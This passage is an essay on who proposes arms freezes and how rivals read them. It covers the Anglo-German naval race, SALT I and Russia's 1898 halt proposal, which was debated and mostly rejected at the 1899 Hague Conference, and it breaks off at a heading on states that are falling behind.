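# Who proposes arms freezes, and how rivals read the offer: from the 1899 Hague Conference to calls for an AI pause

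## What a freeze does to the state ahead and the state behind

In 1898 Russia, short of money for a new generation of field guns, proposed an international halt to the growth of armaments. The better-armed powers saw the proposal as an attempt to stop them where they led. An arms freeze is an agreement to stop increasing, improving or replacing a weapon or capability, without reducing what already exists. Governments and campaigners have since proposed freezes on battleships, nuclear missiles and, in the 2020s, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given date. A freeze can help one rival and hurt another, even though both stop, because rivals are seldom equally strong when it begins and seldom expect their relative positions to stay the same without it.

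### What counts as a freeze

Several other kinds of agreement resemble a freeze. A reduction cuts what states already have, as when the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A ban on use lets states keep their weapons but restricts what armies may do with them. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations handbook on arms control, give the example of the Inhumane Weapons Convention of 1981, which forbids the use of weapons that injure people with undetectable fragments. A numerical ceiling need not match what any state currently holds, so a state below it may build up to it, which a strict freeze would not allow. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1979 and the United States never ratified, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers,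 according to the Atomic Archive's summary, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

A moratorium is a temporary halt that one side can declare alone. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did so in March 1982, when he announced that his country had stopped deploying medium-range missiles in its European territory.

Even a strict freeze has to allow maintenance. The tritium in a thermonuclear warhead has a half-life of 12 years, so a country that replaced nothing would slowly disarm. Randall Forsberg, the American researcher whose 1980 memorandum started the nuclear freeze campaign, therefore proposed allowing maintenance but not modernisation. The two superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, but could repair old weapons or replace them with others of the same type. *The Nuclear Freeze*, from the American National Academies,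 calls this a comprehensive freeze and contrasts it with partial freezes, which cover only some weapons or activities.

The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), was a partial freeze. It fixed the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles and launchers within that number (National Academies, *SALT I Interim Agreement*). The limit also counted launchers under construction, which favoured the Soviet Union. At the signing, the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers in service and none under construction, while the Soviet figure of about 1,618 included unfinished launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

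### Four ways of being ahead

A state can be ahead in how many weapons it has, how good they are, how fast it is adding more, or how much money it can keep spending. It can easily lead in one of these and trail in another.

Britain and Germany did both in their naval race before 1914. Britain led in numbers, with 63 older battleships in 1908 to Germany's 26, according to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958, reprinted 1987). Germany hoped to gain through growth. Its naval leaders planned to lay down three capital ships a year for twenty years, writes Daniel Moran in *Arms Race* (2018), for a fleet of sixty by 1918. They reckoned that Britain would then need ninety and could not afford them. Britain took the lead in quality in 1906 with HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve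 ships of the new type and Germany nine.

A freeze that year would have preserved a British lead of more than two to one if it covered the older battleships, but a lead of only four to three if it covered Dreadnoughts alone.

Germany lost the race because it could not raise enough money. Its government relied for revenue on social groups that resisted new taxes, and in 1909 the Reichstag brought down a government that had tried to reform taxation to pay for three Dreadnoughts a year. A few months earlier, Britain had announced that it would build eight. When war began, Britain had twenty Dreadnoughts and Germany had thirteen.

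The superpowers of 1972 were just as hard to rank, because the answer depended on which weapons were compared. The Soviet Union had more missile launchers and was adding to them quickly. The United States had more warheads and about 450 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 190. But American officials doubted that Congress would ever pay for the full missile-defence system they had planned.

### The projected gap

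Suppose a leader has 100 units of some weapon and a follower has 60, so the gap today is 40. The value of a freeze to each side depends on the projected gap, which is the gap they would expect at some future date without an agreement. If both build at a steady rate, the projected gap is today's gap plus the number of years times the difference between the leader's yearly additions and the follower's. The table shows two versions of the race over five years.

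| Year | Leader adds 20 a year, follower 10 | Leader's margin | Leader adds 10 a year, follower 20 | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 60 | 40 | 100 and 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 and 70 | 50 | 110 and 80 | 30 |
| 2 | 140 and 80 | 60 | 120 and 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 160 and 90 | 70 | 130 and 120 | 10 |
| 4 | 180 and 100 | 80 | 140 and 140 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 and 110 | 90 | 150 and 160 | −10 |

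If the leader builds faster, the gap grows from 40 units to 90 in five years. A freeze today would hold it at 40 and spare the follower the other 50. If the rates are reversed, the follower draws level in the fourth year and is 10 units ahead after the fifth, so the same freeze preserves a lead that the leader would otherwise lose. A freeze therefore favours whichever side expects to lose ground without one.

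A state can be falling behind while it is still ahead, if its relative position is expected to worsen as the race goes on. The slower builder on the right of the table still leads in year three, but its position is steadily getting worse. It would therefore gain from a freeze both in year one, when it leads, and in year six, when it trails.

Something like this happened at sea in the 1860s. By Huntington's figures, France had fifteen ironclad warships built or under construction in May 1861, and Britain had seven. Five years later Britain, with its larger industry, had nineteen and France thirteen. A freeze on ironclads in 1861 would have suited France very well by preserving its lead.

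American officials reasoned the same way about the 1972 agreement. They told those who would defend it to compare it with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement" rather than with an ideal agreement, according to the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*. The United States had not increased its number of strategic missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying some 200 land-based missiles a year, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Five more years at that pace would have widened the gap in launchers from 564 to more than 1,500. The officials also expected the Soviet Union to have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years without the agreement, which limited it to 62. The United States could not compete in numbers before 1978, so it gave up little by agreeing to a freeze.

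The rule depends on how a planner measures the gap. If the leader starts with 100 units and adds 20 a year, and the follower starts with 60 and adds 15, they reach 200 and 135 after five years. The difference has grown from 40 to 65, but the follower has risen from 60 per cent of the leader's strength to 67.5 per cent. Germany's naval planners thought they needed a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. A follower's planner with that target would have refused a freeze at the starting levels, because five more years of building would meet it, while one who measured the gap in ships would have welcomed the freeze.

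### When rivals disagree about the forecast

Each side must estimate the projected gap, usually from poor information and often with a budget to defend. If both expect to lose ground, both can believe that a freeze would help them and a bargain is possible, but if both expect to gain, neither has a reason to stop.

Rivals can misjudge even their current relative strength. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, and the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs, although the two agreed on the size of other countries' armies. Both responded by enlarging their armies. Mutual pessimism makes a freeze possible, but it can just as easily fuel an arms race. In 1909 Britain ordered four extra Dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly building beyond its announced programme.

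In the American argument over a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s, the two sides disagreed about whether the United States was behind. Supporters of the resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982 held that the superpowers were roughly equal, since the Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles while the United States had more warheads and bombers. President Reagan replied that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". Opponents also pointed to the weapons a freeze would stop, among them the MX missile, the Trident II missile and the B-1 and Stealth bombers. On their account, the United States was behind but about to recover, which is when a trailing power has most to lose from a freeze. Supporters expected the Soviet Union to respond to the same weapons, so they doubted that any recovery would last.

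The 1972 agreement also rested on an uncertain forecast. Its American defenders conceded in their briefing notes that the Soviet Union might not have planned to build more land-based missiles than it already had. If so, the freeze on those missiles did not prevent any buildup, but it did replace a guess about Soviet plans with a five-year commitment.

### Effort moves to whatever stays free

A freeze on one weapon releases money, factories and engineers that rivals can use for something else. Huntington wrote that such agreements exclude certain areas from the competition and "direct that competition into other channels". Tulliu and Schmalberger list the same effect among the standard criticisms of arms limitation.

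Suppose the weapons in the numerical example are missile launchers with one warhead each, frozen at 100 for the leader and 60 for the follower. If the leader then fits three warheads to every missile, it has 300 warheads to the follower's 60. If the follower does the same, the totals are 300 and 180, and the gap in warheads has tripled from 40 to 120 without either side adding a launcher.

The 1972 agreement left this channel open because it limited launchers but not bombers or warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains. The United States was already equipping its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. American officials expected these to raise the number of warheads on their Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100. The agreement therefore froze the competition in launchers,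 where the United States expected to lose ground, while allowing the gains it expected in warheads. But an editorial note in the 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay points out that the Soviet Union later matched the MIRV, which made America's own land-based missiles outmoded.

An agreement to limit the number of weapons pushes rivals to improve them instead. Huntington thought some of this shift desirable, because he believed that races in quality lead to war less often than races in quantity. New weapons also tend to help the numerically weaker side, at least for a time, because they reduce the value of the stronger side's existing stock. On this view, a ban on innovation takes away the weaker side's best chance of catching up, which a freeze on numbers alone would leave open.

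Forsberg's plan covered the quality as well as the number of nuclear weapons, but it left out non-nuclear air defence and anti-submarine weapons. Critics objected that American bombers and submarines would stay as they were while the Soviet Union got better at destroying them. Supporters answered that better jamming would keep the existing bombers effective and that no Soviet programme threatened the submarines. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution that included air defences in the freeze. Critics then objected, reasonably, that the addition would make an agreement harder to negotiate and to verify, since inspectors would have to monitor each additional kind of weapon.

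### Lock-in and the catch-up clause

A freeze can stop the gap between two states from widening, but it also makes the existing inequality last. This effect is called lock-in, and it is the usual reason a trailing power refuses a freeze. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles. The Soviet Union rejected it, arguing that it would be frozen into inferiority. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, so by this measure at least it benefited from refusing.

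States sometimes accept having weaker forces than their rivals for a long time, but a freeze that fixes the ratio cannot ensure that later governments will be content with it. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s, France kept a navy about two-thirds as strong as Britain's, though no treaty required it to. In 1922 Japan accepted a lower limit on its battleships than Britain and the United States did, and it kept to the arrangement until new leaders in the 1930s decided that inferiority was incompatible with their ambitions.

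In 1972 the complaint about lock-in came from Americans. Francis Hoeber, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned in *SALT I* (1972) that "apparent, codified Soviet superiority" was an unacceptable basis for American foreign policy. The agreement's defenders compared it with what the Soviet Union might otherwise have built, while Hoeber focused on the agreed totals and how allies would read them. Senators shared his worry and, when they approved the agreement, demanded roughly equal quotas in later treaties.

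One remedy is a catch-up clause, which lets the weaker party improve up to the leader's present level before the freeze binds it. In the example, the leader would stop at 100 and the follower would continue from 60 to 100. A leader that is pulling away has no reason to accept this, since it would trade a growing lead for equality. But a leader on the right-hand side of the table might well accept, because a follower adding 20 units a year would reach 100 after two years and stop there, whereas in an open race it would be 60 units ahead by year ten.

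The submarine terms of 1972 were close to a clause that lets the state behind catch up, but they allowed more than that, because the Soviet limit was well above the American one. The protocol in *1972 SALT I* (1972) let the Soviet Union go from 740 submarine missile launchers to 950 and the United States from 656 to 710, provided that each retired an equal number of older launchers. In 1982, Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a different remedy, in which both superpowers would first reduce their forces to an equal and much lower level and only then freeze them. This would have avoided locking in one side's lead, but the race could have continued while the two sides negotiated the reductions.

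Knowing who would gain from a freeze does not tell us who will propose one. Huntington thought that once one power begins to take a clear lead in numbers, offers are as likely to come from the side ahead as from the side behind. One view is that freezes come mainly from states that are falling behind and want to stop a race they expect to lose. An opposing view is that states in the lead propose them to make a temporary advantage permanent. A third is that rank matters little, and that states ask for a freeze when they can no longer bear the cost of the race or the danger they share with their rivals.

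## Russia's proposal of 1898 and its defeat at The Hague

Russia's call for a halt to armaments began in February 1898 as a plan to avoid buying new field guns. By the time the powers met at The Hague in May 1899, Russian ministers had turned it into a proposal about troops and budgets, and Russia had decided to buy the guns after all.

### The French and German guns

A typical field gun of the 1880s jolted backwards when it fired, so the crew had to aim it again before the next shot. France's standard gun, an 1877 model, rolled back one to two metres and fired one round every five minutes, according to Stevenson's *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914* (2018).

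The French 75 mm gun of 1897 solved the problem of recoil by letting the barrel move while the carriage stayed still. The barrel slid back more than a metre along a cradle, a brake worked by fluid and compressed air absorbed the force, and the barrel then returned with the sights still on the target. This design made it the first successful quick-firing field gun. The prototypes of 1894 could already fire up to 22 rounds a minute. A steel shield protected the crew. France developed the gun in secret and paid for its production from an account supposedly for demolishing the fortifications of Paris. The public did not see it until 14 July 1899, two weeks before the Hague conference ended.

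The German army had asked the arms firm Krupp for a quick-firing gun in 1892, but Krupp could not make one that worked. The army settled for the FK 96, a simpler Krupp design that still jumped with each shot. It fired five to nine rounds a minute, two to three times as fast as the gun it replaced. The French waited until Germany had committed to the FK 96, at a cost of 140 million marks, before they deployed the 75 mm. In 1898, Germany had better field guns than Russia and much worse ones than France, but it did not yet know how much worse.

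### Kuropatkin's ten-year halt

Russia's war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, briefed Tsar Nicholas II on both guns in February 1898. Russia's field guns fired one round a minute. Kuropatkin estimated that the FK 96 and a new model Russia was developing could each fire six. He also estimated that quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles and its rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. Russia was spending heavily on its navy and on a build-up in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow.

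Kuropatkin therefore proposed that the two empires agree to put off renewing their artillery for ten years and to ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute. This limit was three times the firing rate of Russia's existing guns but half that of the new models, so both armies could have improved their old guns a little without replacing them.

The proposal was a fairly even-handed bargain between the two states. Neither had yet re-equipped with quick-firing guns. Kuropatkin argued that once one power adopted such a weapon, every other would have to copy it "feverishly", and that the moment suited both Russia and Austria-Hungary. He wanted to prevent a race that would have cost Russia 130 million roubles and Austria-Hungary 100 million, and might have left neither better placed against the other. Russia would have saved more, but Austria-Hungary had less money to spare and later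 had great trouble paying for its quick-firing guns.

However, the plan did nothing about Germany, which was already replacing its guns. Russia and Austria-Hungary would have stayed level with each other but fallen behind Germany, and in a war Russia might well have had to face the German army too.

### From guns to soldiers

Nicholas liked the idea and told Kuropatkin to take it to the foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev. Muraviev agreed that German re-equipment made the matter urgent, but he saw that an agreement between two powers would weaken both against the rest. He also expected Germany to oppose any arrangement that restricted its Austrian ally, and he thought it almost impossible to stop the spread of an invention. Troop numbers and military budgets would be easier to monitor, and a limit on them might benefit Russia more than others because its standing army was so large.

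In early 1899 the Russian government's *Official Messenger* published a survey of the world's armies, which Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* reproduces. By its count, Russia had more than 1,000,000 men under arms in peacetime, France 589,000, Germany 585,000, Austria-Hungary 365,000 and Italy 174,000. A freeze at those levels would have given Russia and its ally France a lasting margin of about 465,000 men over Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy combined.

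A freeze on budgets would have suited Russia too. Russia had the largest army budget in Europe, at 772.5 million francs to Germany's 675 million, and spent about a third less per soldier than Germany.

But these peacetime figures exaggerate Russia's strength. According to the same survey, Russia, France and Austria-Hungary could each field 2.5 million men on mobilisation, and Germany could mobilise 2.23 million within ten days. Russia had long distances to cover and few railways, so it needed more men under arms in peacetime to be equally ready for war.

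Muraviev's change was still large. Kuropatkin had wanted to freeze the quality of guns, in which Russia was falling behind, but Muraviev preferred to freeze the number of soldiers, in which Russia was ahead. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, describes the Russian aim as stopping the growth of armaments without upsetting the balance of power. That is accurate for the balance of 1898, but Germany was enlarging its army, and a freeze would have denied it the better position it expected to reach within a few years.

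### The two circulars

On 24 August 1898 Muraviev handed the foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a printed note inviting their governments to a conference. Holls (1900), one of the American delegates, gives the full text in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*. Muraviev wrote that military spending was damaging prosperity "at its very source" and that governments were paying hundreds of millions for weapons that a new discovery might make worthless the next day. He warned that if this went on, it would lead to the catastrophe that armaments were supposed to prevent. He asked the powers to discuss how to end "the progressive development of the present armaments". He did not mention field guns and gave no figures or period of years.

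Muraviev told the British ambassador, Sir Charles Scott, that the Tsar was not asking for general disarmament and expected only gradual results. He thought the offer would impress people because it came from "the Sovereign of the largest military Power", whose resources no parliament could restrict. Russia thus presented itself to the other powers as a military leader willing to stop, though six months earlier its war minister had told the Tsar what it would cost to keep up.

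The second circular, of 11 January 1899, was more specific. Muraviev listed eight subjects, of which four concerned the growth or improvement of weapons:

- The powers would agree not to increase their land and sea forces, or the budgets for them, for a fixed period, and would study how to reduce both later.
- They would ban new firearms of any kind, new explosives, and powders stronger than those in use.
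- They would restrict the use of the most powerful existing explosives in land warfare and ban the dropping of explosives from balloons.
- They would ban submarines in naval battles and stop building warships with rams.

The other four subjects were the treatment of the wounded in naval war, the protection of rescue boats, the laws of war, and the settlement of disputes through mediation and arbitration.

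Muraviev left quick-firing field guns off the list, although they had prompted the initiative. Delegates could still raise them under the ban on new firearms, and at The Hague they did so briefly. Muraviev also told Scott that Russia was not committed to the items and might be unable to support some of them. When the conference voted on banning submarines and rams, Russia abstained on both.

### Why Russia went on after deciding to buy

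In the summer of 1898 the Russian War Ministry decided it had to adopt quick-firing guns. According to Stevenson, the ministry feared that Austria-Hungary would adopt them and wrongly believed that Germany already had. Officials wrote that Russian artillery must follow the Western armies "in order not to fall behind them", though they expected great difficulty paying for the guns and making them quickly. Kuropatkin told the French that he could wait no longer, at least for his front-line corps, and would probably buy abroad.

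The decision helps explain why field guns were missing from the January list. The cost of the guns, usually given as Russia's motive, explains why Kuropatkin suggested a freeze in February, but it cannot fully explain why Russia kept promoting one after deciding to pay for them.

Money still mattered, because Russia had other military costs and needed foreign loans. Its finance minister assured the Germans that the country could afford to rearm, but a government that depends on lenders has good reason to say so. The Tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Alexei, argued that armaments kept the peace and that Russia could pay for the guns, and Nicholas agreed that Russia must not appear unable to compete. Given this concern for appearances, the finance minister's assurance is weak evidence that the strain had passed.

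The Foreign Ministry also hoped that a reputation for peacefulness would make it easier to expand in East Asia. Russia's later terms fit this motive well. Colonel Gilinsky, its military expert at The Hague, wanted to exempt colonial troops from the freeze and to count Russian troops in Central Asia and the Amur district, on the Chinese border, as colonial. Russia could then have kept reinforcing the Far East while the armies of Europe stayed the same size.

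Nicholas had his own reasons for the proposal: he had been reading Ivan Bloch's *The War of the Future*, and he met Bloch. Bloch argued that artillery had become twelve to fifteen times more powerful since 1870, and that a new war would be long, bankrupt the nations that fought it and have no real winner. *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015) describes Bloch's book as the inspiration for the Tsar's invitation. Stevenson's account begins instead with Kuropatkin's briefing, and the very specific terms of the first plan support that account. Bloch's influence is easier to see in the August circular, which warned of general ruin.

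An EBSCO reference article attributes the idea of a ten-year moratorium to the finance minister, who hoped to bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. This differs from the plan Stevenson found, which was Kuropatkin's and involved only Austria-Hungary. But the article is probably right that Nicholas was more idealistic than his ministers. He seems to have believed in the proposal, while Kuropatkin wanted to save money and Muraviev wanted diplomatic advantages. The text could serve all three partly because it was so vague.

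### How the powers first reacted

Governments were mostly hostile to the proposal in private, though polite about it in public. The American chargé d'affaires in St Petersburg, Herbert Peirce, reported in November 1898 that every diplomat he had talked to was sceptical and that most thought the proposal utopian. Russian newspapers were silent because their government had forbidden them to discuss it. Some foreign journals doubted the Tsar's good faith, pointing to the recent growth of Russia's army and navy and to its conduct in China.

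Kaiser Wilhelm II thought the proposal was meant to relieve the "heavy drain on the resources" of a Russian Empire that could not keep pace. He said he would take part in the conference, but added, "I'll keep my dagger at my side during the waltz". Hucker adds that many in Europe's foreign ministries shared this view. They were right about how the plan began, though they had no access to Kuropatkin's figures. Austria-Hungary, the partner Kuropatkin had originally wanted, also privately opposed arms limits.

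The French had more to lose than the Germans. Russia had not consulted them beforehand, on the grounds that Germany and its allies would have rejected anything that came from France and Russia together. Kuropatkin had to go to Paris to repair relations. He found that the army chiefs, the war minister and President Félix Faure feared that Russia would deprive France of the 75 mm gun to save itself the expense of buying one, and that France would then lose a chance to recover Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871. Kuropatkin assured them that Russia wanted to limit arms, not abolish them, and France agreed to attend. The French fear was reasonable, since a ceiling of three rounds a minute would have ruled out their new gun. France's lead over Germany in field artillery lasted for about a decade.

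In Britain, Arthur Balfour, who was temporarily in charge of the Foreign Office, replied with warm approval. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, accepted the invitation in October but doubted that anyone could find a formula to satisfy all the European powers. In January, Muraviev complained that several countries, including Britain, had begun to arm further since August. Salisbury answered that Russia had done the same.

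The War Office was more suspicious. It warned the British delegates that the conference might be a trick to reduce Britain's naval strength until a coalition of other powers could challenge it. It also argued that better weapons made wars shorter, citing 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and 21 so far in the nineteenth. The fear of a coalition had some basis, since Britain spent 554 million francs a year on its navy while France, Germany and Russia together spent about 648 million, according to figures on Econlib. However, a freeze would have preserved Britain's margin over each of them. *The Limitation of Armaments* (Wehberg, 1921) records that George Goschen, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament in March 1899 that Britain would cut its building plans if the other powers did the same.

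The United States accepted at once. It had little at stake, because its army was far smaller than those of the European powers.

### Gilinsky's five-year freeze

The conference opened on 18 May 1899, the Tsar's birthday, and assigned armaments to its First Committee. Its Belgian chairman, Auguste Beernaert, left the limits on troops and budgets until late June because he expected them to be the hardest to agree on. Gilinsky then presented the Russian draft for armies. The powers would agree not to increase the number of troops they kept at home in peacetime for five years. If possible, they would also set a number for each country, excluding colonial troops. They would hold their military budgets at the present level for the same five years.

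Gilinsky argued that none of this was new, since Germany already fixed the size of its army for several years at a time and Russia fixed its military budget for five. He also denied that Russia stood to gain. Russia called up between 26 and 29.5 per cent of its young men, he said, while other states took at least twice that share, so Russia was giving up more room to expand its army than anyone else. This was his best answer to the suspicion that Russia was protecting its lead in numbers, but Russia could not easily have paid to train and equip more men. By exempting the troops in Asia, Gilinsky had also kept some of the room to expand that he claimed to be giving up.

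Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff replied for Germany that its people were "not crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes" and were growing richer every year. He then argued against counting soldiers, because an army's strength also depended on the length of service, the training of reserves, the railways, the fortresses and the position of its units. A state could therefore become much stronger without adding any men, he said. Other states might not be able to copy its method, so they had to be free to respond in their own way.

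He also quickly saw the problem with colonial troops. Some territories outside a mother country were so close to it that soldiers stationed there would certainly fight in a European war. Countries overseas could hardly agree to limit their own forces while the colonial armies that threatened them were free to grow.

Finally, he raised an objection particular to Germany, whose army law at the time provided for a steady increase in troops until 1902 or 1903. Germany therefore could not keep its army at the same size for even two years in a row. This objection probably mattered most to Berlin. Germany had fewer troops than Russia and was catching up, so it would have borne much of the real burden of a freeze.

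According to *The Two Hague Conferences*, a history of the 1899 and 1907 meetings, Gilinsky conceded that railways were important but argued that a country with good railways could manage with a smaller army because it could move its soldiers quickly. This was a fair reply to the claim that Germany needed to expand, but it also supported Schwarzhoff's argument that the number of soldiers was a poor measure of strength.

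Two Dutch delegates took Russia's side. One of them, Abraham van Karnebeek, accepted that some countries could afford their armies but asked whether national defence required such spending, or whether governments were spending because their rivals did. Dimitri Stancioff of Bulgaria said that armed peace was ruinous for small states, which needed the money for farming and industry. Serbia's delegate also supported the Russian proposals. Only Germany and Austria-Hungary voted against sending the proposals to a committee for study.

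The military experts on that committee rejected the draft, with only Gilinsky in favour. They reported that it would be very difficult to fix troop numbers for five years without also regulating the other parts of national defence. Regulating those parts by treaty would be no less difficult, they said, because each country organised them differently.

### Sweden's objection

Baron Carl Bildt, who represented Sweden and Norway, wanted a limit on armaments but could not vote for the Russian proposal. He complained that it treated a modern army the same as one that was out of date or still being reformed. The organisation of much of the Swedish army went back two centuries, and he could not agree to keep it as it was "even for five years". He also pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between armies fit for attack and those, like his own, that could only defend.

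Bildt was objecting to lock-in. Sweden and Norway had no part in the rivalry between the great powers and were not trying to overtake anyone, but they had begun to modernise late, and a freeze would have stopped them halfway. Gilinsky had already said he would allow exceptions for overseas countries whose armies were small or still taking shape. A similar exception in Europe would have met much of Bildt's objection, but it would also have given every other government a reason to describe its own army as unfinished.

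### Scheine's three-year limit on naval budgets

Captain Scheine of Russia proposed that each government set a total naval budget and not raise it for three years. Each would also announce in advance the tonnage of the warships it meant to build, the number of its officers and men, and its spending on coastal defences. It would not have to say what types of ship it was building.

This was more of a ceiling than a freeze. Governments did not have to start from their current spending, and Scheine said that Russia would go about 10 per cent above its current budget. Several delegates saw that a government unsure of its rivals' figures would set its own very high to be safe, and might then build more ships than it would have without an agreement.

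Britain, France, the United States and Portugal also objected that they could not bind their parliaments, which had to approve the spending. According to Wehberg, some lawyers who later studied the conference thought this a poor argument. Only the Netherlands spoke in favour of the plan. Scheine persuaded the naval subcommittee to ask governments for new instructions, by seven votes to one with seven abstentions. But the full committee decided there was too little time and left the matter for later study.

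### The votes on rifles

The conference came closest to agreeing on a freeze when it discussed infantry rifles. The committee first considered a joint Dutch and Russian text under which the powers would use only their existing rifles for five years. They could improve these rifles but not change the type or calibre. Schwarzhoff asked who would decide when an improved rifle had become a new type. He said that in doubtful cases an honest government would have to show its new model to its rivals and ask their permission to adopt it. The committee rejected the text.

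It then turned to a separate Russian proposal with detailed limits for rifles, including a minimum weight of 4 kilograms, a minimum calibre of 6.5 millimetres and a maximum of 25 shots a minute. Schwarzhoff pointed out that the rifles of six countries, including Germany, already weighed less than 4 kilograms. Only the Netherlands, Persia and Bulgaria joined Russia in supporting the proposal.

The committee also voted on a ban on automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted, and on a last Dutch version of the freeze. This version added a clause allowing countries whose rifles had no magazine or a calibre above 8 millimetres to catch up by adopting an existing modern model. Wehberg lists each country's votes.

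| Country | Freeze on existing rifles | Ban on automatic rifles | Freeze with a catch-up clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | No | No |
| Austria-Hungary | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No |
| Italy | No | No | No |
| United States | No | No | No |
| France | No | Abstained | No |
| Japan | No | Abstained | No |
| Turkey | No | Abstained | No |
| Portugal | No | Abstained | Abstained |
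| Serbia | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Romania | Abstained | Abstained | Yes, with reservations |
| Sweden and Norway | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| Belgium | Not recorded | Yes | Not recorded |
| Bulgaria | Yes, on a condition | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Siam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
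| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

States voted largely according to their strength. Every great power except Russia opposed both versions of the freeze, and nearly all of Russia's supporters were small or weak states. But Turkey sided with the opponents throughout, and Serbia and Portugal did so at first.

The great powers had hardly any lead in rifles to defend. Holls reports that the Russian delegate argued this was the right moment to stop because the armies all had much the same rifle. But the great powers wanted to keep the freedom to adopt the next rifle. They had the money and the arms factories to replace their rifles when a better one came along, and many of the smaller states would have struggled to follow.

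On rifles, at least, most of the small states at The Hague preferred restrictions that would save them money. Admiral Sir John Fisher of Britain had predicted the opposite in the debate on naval guns, saying that small nations would not want to restrict inventions because they had to make up in quality what they lacked in numbers. Huntington later argued much the same about the weaker side in an arms race.

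Some states worried that a freeze would leave them with inferior rifles. Bulgaria would accept one only if every country could improve its rifle to match the most advanced model that any army had introduced. This would have let Bulgaria catch up with the leaders and respond if a country outside the agreement brought in something better. The final Dutch text was less generous but met part of this concern, and Serbia and Romania moved to support it. It won by ten votes to eight, but the majority was of little use because the eight opponents included all the powers whose spending the others were trying to keep up with. The committee treated the proposal as rejected.

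### Field guns and the American position

Delegates then considered a general agreement to stop improving field artillery, the weapon that had prompted Russia's proposal. The main aim was to save money. The chairman first asked whether such an agreement should still allow every country to adopt the best type already in use. Only the United States, Belgium, Italy, Persia, Serbia and Siam said yes. No country voted for the freeze itself, and by Holls's account Russia and Bulgaria abstained.

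Armies differed much more in their field guns than in their rifles, so a freeze without a catch-up clause would have locked in large inequalities. A freeze with such a clause would have saved very little money, since most countries would have had to re-equip anyway. The right to copy the best gun in use, the French 75 mm, would also have been worth little to other countries, because France was hiding its recoil brake even from Russia.

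The Russians did not press the matter, with good reason. A freeze at existing types would have stopped them from buying the guns they had chosen, and they could not openly defend a right to catch up without admitting they were behind.

Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, told the committee that his government did not think limits on military inventions would help keep the peace. He also used Russia's argument about cost against its proposal to ban stronger gunpowders. A new powder might be more powerful yet burn at a lower temperature, he said, which would damage the barrel less and make guns last longer. A ban could therefore make armies more expensive. The committee rejected the ban unanimously.

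The Americans were more reserved on troops and budgets. Captain Alfred Mahan read a statement that the United States did not want to tell Europe what to do, and that its own forces were too small to burden anyone else or to be worth discussing. The American delegates treated the size of armies as a European question, but declined to limit inventions, in which their industry could compete.

### What the conference adopted instead

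After the experts rejected Gilinsky's draft, Bildt warned the committee that the public would find its work inadequate, and Léon Bourgeois of France suggested that the committee at least state a principle. He said France could bear its military costs as easily as Germany, but both would be richer if they put some of that money to productive use. The committee unanimously adopted his resolution that a limit on military spending was "greatly to be desired" for the material and moral welfare of mankind.

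The full conference accepted this and added two formal wishes. The first was that governments examine a possible agreement on armed forces and war budgets. The second was that they study new types and calibres of rifles and naval guns with the aim of reaching an agreement. Neither was binding, and when Russia called a second conference for 1907, it left arms limitation off the programme.

The delegates did agree to one temporary restriction on a new weapon, a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The military subcommittee had wanted a permanent ban, but Crozier persuaded the full committee to set a time limit. He argued that balloons were still too inaccurate to be of much military use, and that governments should be free to reconsider if someone invented a better machine.

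## The view that freezes are proposed by states falling behind

The Kaiser thought Russia had proposed its halt of 1898 because it could not keep pace. During the Cold War, some American officials and strategists applied much the same idea to the Soviet Union as a general rule. In a 1981 memo, now in the Reagan Library, a White House staff member claimed that the Soviets "characteristically seek arms control agreements when they see us forging ahead". The memo was about a treaty against weapons in space that Moscow had just proposed. State Department analysts thought the performance of the new American space shuttle had probably prompted the proposal, and the staff member agreed.

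The strategist Colin Gray, who advised the American government, made the fullest case for this view in papers reprinted after his death in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026). His best-known attack on arms control, *House of Cards* (1992), argues instead that rivals lose interest in limits as they become more inclined to fight. Dodge (2026) restates the older suspicion in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, writing that America's adversaries today use negotiations to restrain the American weapons that trouble them most while keeping as much freedom as possible to develop their own.

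### The argument and its weak points

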